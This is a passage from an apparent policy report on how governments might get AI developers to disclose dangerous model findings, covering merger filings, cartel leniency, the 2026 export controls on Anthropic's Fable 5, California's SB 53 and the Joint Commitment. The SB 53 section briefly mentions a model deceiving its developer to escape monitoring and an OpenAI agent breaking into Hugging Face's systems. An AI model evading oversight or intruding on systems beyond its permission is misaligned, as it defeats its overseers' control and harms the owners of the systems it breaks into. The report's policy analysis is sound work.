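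Companies can also avoid creating damaging documents. Competition lawyers routinely train executives to write carefully, partly to prevent exaggerated claims about crushing rivals and partly because officials may read what they write. This advice is sensible, but it can leave officials with polished presentations instead of candid ones. An AI developer could similarly avoid a written record of a worrying result by discussing it only in conversation.

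### The expanded merger form

The FTC tried to get more information by asking for it directly, through an expanded filing form that took effect in February 2025. The old form had changed little in 46 years. The new one added 20 categories of documents and information, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes Down New HSR Form*. All five commissioners, from both parties, had voted for the new form.

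The federal court in Texas struck the form down a year later, holding that the FTC had not shown, as the statute requires, that the new information was "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether a deal would break competition law. The FTC itself said the form more than tripled the time and expense of filing, according to National Law Review's *District Court Vacates Rule Substantially Revising HSR Premerger Notification Form* (2026). In March 2026, an appeals court refused to keep the form in force while the FTC appealed.

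For now, companies can use either the old or the new HSR form (Ciani-Dausch, Schwartz and Belin, 2026, *Fifth Circuit Denies FTC’s Motion to Stay Ruling That Invalidated New HSR*). The old form is much cheaper to complete, so a company probably has little reason to volunteer the extra information in the new one unless it expects a faster decision.

The FTC and the Justice Department asked for public comments on a replacement in March, including on how filing rules should treat acquihires. The docket had only 55 comments in June, according to National Law Review's *HSR Form Dispute* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce, the business group that led the lawsuit, objected that the agencies were still starting from the rejected form. The appeal is on hold until 31 December, and the FTC says it expects to propose a new rule by the end of the year.

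Extra information may be useful, but the FTC's defeat shows that an agency needs evidence of that before imposing the cost of providing it on thousands of harmless deals. A few safety questions for developers of the most advanced models would cost far less in total, but they would still need a separate legal basis because most of them would have little to do with competition.

### From cartels to AI developers

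A cartel member usually knows that it broke the law, while an AI developer may have only a test result that its own staff disagree about. Governments would therefore have to define what developers should report before they could offer them the same automatic immunity. They might list dangerous abilities and say how strong the evidence must be, or require a report whenever a result makes a developer change its safeguards. Without a definition, a developer could honestly disagree with officials about whether a finding counted, and officials could withdraw its immunity by calling the report late.

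Once a developer reports a danger, the government also has to deal with it. When a company leaves a cartel and confesses, officials can forgive its part in an offence that is ending. But a developer that reports a dangerous ability still has the model and may want to give an investor access to it, so no sensible government would promise to approve that deal in return for reporting the danger.

But cartel leniency has always been limited. It protects a company from criminal charges, but the company still has to stop colluding, and customers can still sue it for damages. Governments could similarly promise not to punish an AI developer for a finding or for reporting it, while remaining free to require better security before approving the investment. A developer would still lose something by disclosing a severe finding, so this promise would help it less than immunity helps a cartel member.

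The race to confess is harder to reproduce with AI, since a developer may be the only company that knows about its model's failure. A cloud company may also know if its staff work inside the developer or it has tested the model itself. If a government protected only the first partner to report, some findings might come out sooner, but a developer could respond by telling its partner less, leaving fewer people able to spot a problem. Protecting both partners and their employees seems safer, though it would put less pressure on them to report.

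The finding about detection applies better to AI. Cartel members and most of the polluters in these studies had more reason to confess when they thought officials might find out anyway, and this does not depend on whether the secret is a past offence or an uncertain risk. The environmental record also gives officials good reason to expect that AI developers would disclose mostly minor problems under a voluntary scheme, which strengthens the case for required tests. In a deal review, the developer wants quick approval, which gives officials a convenient moment to ask for the test results but also gives the developer its strongest reason to hide them.

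## What AI developers disclosed under unpublished rules in 2026

The closest available evidence on how AI developers behave when they cannot predict officials' decisions comes from American reviews of new models in 2026. These reviews concerned releases, not investments, so they are only a rough guide to deals. In a model review, a developer may lose sales of a product it has already paid to build, while in a deal review it may lose money it has not yet received. Officials also ask directly about a model's dangers when reviewing its release, but seldom when reviewing a deal. In both cases, though, the developer depends on officials who know less about its models than it does, and in 2026 the American government kept its criteria private.

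### Sharing before the controls

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its new model, Mythos, was too good at hacking to release to the public. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company coordinated with American security agencies and gave the model to 12 launch partners, then to about 40 more software companies, so that they could fix flaws in their own products. It also sent the government a list of 111 other organisations, many of them abroad, that it wanted to give access to, and the administration approved the list.

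On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would also hand over new models for security testing before release. Within a week the announcement was gone from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). White House officials had ordered its removal, and in June they told the department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models without publishing the results.

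President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), asked officials to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Officials had originally planned on 90 days, according to Just Security, and the shorter period made the industry less hostile.

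The order states that it does not create a compulsory licence. But the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. A developer therefore has to approach the government to find out whether its model is covered, and it starts disclosing information before it gets an answer.

### The export controls of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for general use. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

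Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day, according to Herrera and Nolan. At least five other companies contacted officials, Axios reports.

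The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. When that failed, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign staff in the United States, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

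Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic argued that other public models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable to do.

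Officials and reporters have since offered several explanations. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "refused" to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Business Recorder. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* points to possible access by China, a concern Anthropic says the White House never raised in their talks. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that other departments had not reviewed the decision, because no such review was required.

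These explanations could all be true, but another developer would draw a different lesson from each. If Sacks is right, the developer should respond faster when someone reports a flaw. If the worry was China, it should check its foreign customers more carefully, and a quick fix to the safeguards might not have helped.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, and both models returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and thought both extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards on a model that the government had blocked. Outsiders have only Anthropic's account of this because CAISI had stopped publishing.

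### A limited release and a private framework

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June, while the controls on Fable were still in force. It said it had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities beforehand and had limited the release at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes this statement, along with a post in which Sam Altman called the limit "bad news".

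OpenAI had apparently spent two weeks negotiating for approval of a wide release, which the administration had reportedly cleared by 8 July. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that Altman then called the talks "a very productive process", while the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision.

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the start of August and presented it to invited companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) first reported that officials would not publish it. Companies had sent back edits to a draft, but officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version, so the companies were relying largely on memory, according to a September Axios *Scoop* (2026).

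An earlier Axios *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents. The framework excludes open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The government must keep submitted models in secure systems and log who uses them, which should reassure developers worried about leaks.

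Protect Democracy, a campaign group, asked for the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government cited exemptions for classified information, for material that other laws protect, and for privileged internal documents. The exemption for internal documents seems to fit the framework poorly, because officials had presented it to the companies it concerned.

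Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that officials could publish the definitions and criteria without revealing sensitive test details. The same is true of investment screening. A definition that officials read aloud to company staff is unlikely to be the most sensitive part of the framework.

### Did developers tell the government more?

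Anthropic promised more after the controls. It offered government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and reports on misuse before it published them. It also offered staff and computing power for joint research. OpenAI submitted its next major model, Astra, for review, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

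Developers seem to have cooperated partly out of fear of the government. Asked how officials could get the next developer to cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal". A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). The record of environmental regulation also suggests that companies disclose more after enforcement comes close to them.

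But much of this sharing began before June. Anthropic describes its promises as building on nearly two years of joint testing, and OpenAI's relationship with CAISI goes back to the Biden administration. Google, xAI and Microsoft made their testing agreements in May. The controls may have expanded and sped up an existing practice.

Promises are also weaker evidence than records of what companies handed over. CBS News points out that neither the government nor a developer has to publish the result of a review, or even reveal that one took place. Outsiders therefore cannot count the dangerous findings officials received before and after 12 June, or tell whether any developer left one out.

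Officials also may not have wanted models much earlier. At the August meeting, they reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their final form. Meta has gone further, proposing that developers give the government partly trained models, along with technical staff, while training continues. But *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) explains that Meta offers this in place of a review before release, because it thinks the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month. A developer may therefore share models early partly to protect its release date.

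### Did Anthropic's candour count against it?

Anthropic had said publicly that models like Mythos were dangerous, and officials treated them as dangerous. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national-security threats because they did not pass the bar Mythos had set. A developer that described the same abilities less vividly might have attracted less attention.

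After the administration approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, the company privately told officials that it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the growing list damaged trust, especially because it included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release.

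This is a reasonable case that candour made the ban more likely, but it doesn't show that silence would have been safer. Officials had known about Mythos for two months without banning it, and they acted after hearing from Amazon. Fable was on sale to the public, so anyone could test it and report what they found. If Anthropic had said nothing about its model's hacking ability and Amazon had then revealed it, officials might well have treated the company more harshly. A person familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the jailbreak as an isolated problem, which is a complaint about its response rather than its earlier warnings.

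A published scale for judging jailbreaks might have prevented the dispute. One source told Axios that the government could perhaps have avoided export controls if it had agreed with the industry on how severe a jailbreak must be to cause alarm. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do with other tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
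- how much work an attacker would need to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the first score would have been low because weaker models could find the same flaws. Officials who disagreed would have had to say which score they thought was wrong. Developers would also know which discoveries were serious enough to report at once. The scale is a draft, and Anthropic has an interest in a scale that would have cleared its own product.

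Amazon's report is an actual case of a partner telling the government about a problem in a developer's model. Amazon also competes with Anthropic, as CEPA notes, so other developers may now share less with their own investors. Anthropic has not obviously done so. It reviewed the report with Amazon and is developing the scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

### Companies that kept their distance

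Some companies may have told the government less because they couldn't find out what it wanted. Semafor reported industry concern that developers not briefed by officials would stay out of the voluntary review because they knew too little about it. This was a prediction, and nobody has published a list of companies that stayed out. Many developers with less advanced systems would probably have fallen outside the framework anyway.

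If the concern is right, the private framework works worst for the companies officials know least about. A large developer can ask an official what a vague phrase means, but a small one that discovers a dangerous ability may not know whether to report it, whom to tell, or how reporting would affect its release. Just Security notes that the law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. Large companies can follow that advice much more easily.

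Even well-connected companies became cautious about asking questions. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), summarising a Politico report, reports that industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it imposed export controls on them too. An adviser to leading developers said they seemed to be "walking on eggshells". A developer could hand over its models when asked and still not volunteer an ambiguous test result, because asking whether it counted might itself cause trouble.

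Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gave companies another reason to worry. The Defense Department wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. After the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the company's models and labelled it a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American business. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* reports that a judge found the blacklisting unlawful, but the Center for American Progress says the administration is still fighting for the label in court.

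Nobody has shown that this dispute caused the June controls. The government lifted them within 18 days, and it also asked OpenAI, which had signed its own Pentagon contract, to limit a release. But even without proof of retaliation, a developer may decide not to report a problem if it thinks officials with a grudge might use the report against it. Developers couldn't rule that out because the criteria were unpublished.

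### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, makes some disclosure compulsory. Since January 2026 it has covered developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, and it puts most of its duties on those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must:

- publish a safety framework, explaining how they judge and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it
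- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises their assessments of those risks and the role of any outside testers
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months
- report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

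The law defines a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It forbids materially false statements about such risks and protects employees who report them. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that lawmakers wanted SB 53 to produce evidence for later policy (Ziosi, 2026). Developers design their own safeguards and publish their reasoning, and the state checks their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches. Several contributors to the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the incident reports, so they are well informed but have a stake in the subject.

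The definition of an incident leaves large gaps. Theft of a model's files or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. State laws did not cover an OpenAI agent's break-in to Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios. The federal framework reportedly has no process for publicly reporting such incidents.

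The $1 million fine is also small, about a ten-thousandth of 1% of Anthropic's value in June, which was $965 billion. Bad publicity or a lawsuit from investors would probably worry a company of that size more. But the law does make an omission easier to notice, because anyone can see when a developer releases a model without the required report.

SB 53 could help officials who review deals, because they can read the public reports without asking the developer for anything. The Office of Emergency Services may also pass incident reports to the federal government. That possibility could make a developer more careful about what it writes, since a state law can't control how federal officials use the report when reviewing an investment.

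### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September the president and the heads of leading AI companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have both an internal team and an outside auditor check that the monitoring works. An independent board committee would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the text at length.

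Business Today's *Trump's AI push* explains that the companies can choose their own auditors and need not publish the findings, and that the document sets no penalties. A developer could therefore keep all its promises without telling the government about any dangerous results. Still, the audits would create written records and make more people aware of a problem, which would make hiding it riskier.

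The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, welcomed the commitment's flexibility but complained that it describes the companies' duties without setting limits on the government. The commitment does not specify which agency decides whether controls are "robust", whether a good audit protects a developer, or when officials may turn to export controls. The FTC might be able to punish a company for breaking a public promise, but the commitment doesn't establish whether other agencies would wait for the FTC to act.

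If an auditor approved a developer's controls in March and a rival reported a jailbreak in April, none of the four promises would stop the Commerce Department from ordering the model offline the same day, as it did with Fable. The developer would be unable to predict the result even if it had done everything it publicly agreed to do.

The next table compares the commitment with the other two arrangements.

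| | Federal review framework | SB 53 | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the terms public? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must developers take part? | Officially, no | Yes, above the thresholds | No |
| What does the government receive? | Access to models before release; any other duties are unknown | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Nothing specified |
| What must developers publish? | Nothing | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Nothing |
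| What happens if they don't comply? | The order sets no penalty, but officials have pointed to export controls | Up to $1 million per violation | The document sets no penalty |

### Sharing between developers

Developers can also learn about dangers from each other, but competition law limits what rivals may agree on. In 2000 the FTC and the Justice Department published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with a safe harbour for most collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of each affected market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, calling them out of date. They offered no replacement at the time and told companies to consult the statutes and court decisions. Both Republican FTC commissioners voted against the withdrawal, and one of them, Ferguson, later became the agency's chairman.

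The leading AI developers probably lost less than smaller companies did. In the earlier example of five developers with 15% to 30% of a market each, any two would exceed the 20% limit. The leading developers still lost the guidelines' explanation of how officials would weigh a collaboration's benefits against its harms. A group of companies can still ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but an answer can take months, which is too slow for responding to a newly discovered jailbreak.

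The legal risk depends on what the companies share or agree to do. If one developer warns another that attackers have found a way past a common safeguard, neither learns anything about prices or customers, and the public benefits. An agreement not to release any model above a certain hacking ability for three months carries much more legal risk, because it keeps products off the market. A safety motive might not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that banning competitive bids among engineers would protect the public from unsafe buildings.

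The withdrawal doesn't seem to have stopped the less risky forms of sharing. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities. In June 2026 Anthropic began drafting its jailbreak scale with three of its largest competitors and partners. The Joint Commitment's signatories agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices.

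Antitrust doubt may still have had an effect despite these examples, because lawyers advise in private and an exchange they prevented would leave no public trace. The doubt probably matters most for agreements to slow down, which some developers now favour. Amodei called for "pacing the frontier" in September, and Pielemeier and colleagues report that Anthropic wants a government agency that can block dangerous releases and an international body that can control pauses. Rules from a public body would raise far fewer antitrust problems than a private agreement between rivals.

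The president's signature on the Joint Commitment may make a federal case less likely, but state attorneys general and private companies can also sue under competition law. A small developer might sue if the signatories agreed on an audit standard that only they could afford. Congress could remove much of the legal doubt with a narrow exemption for sharing safety findings. It passed a similar exemption in 2015 for companies that exchange information about cyber threats, but gave that law an expiry date and let it lapse for several weeks in 2025.
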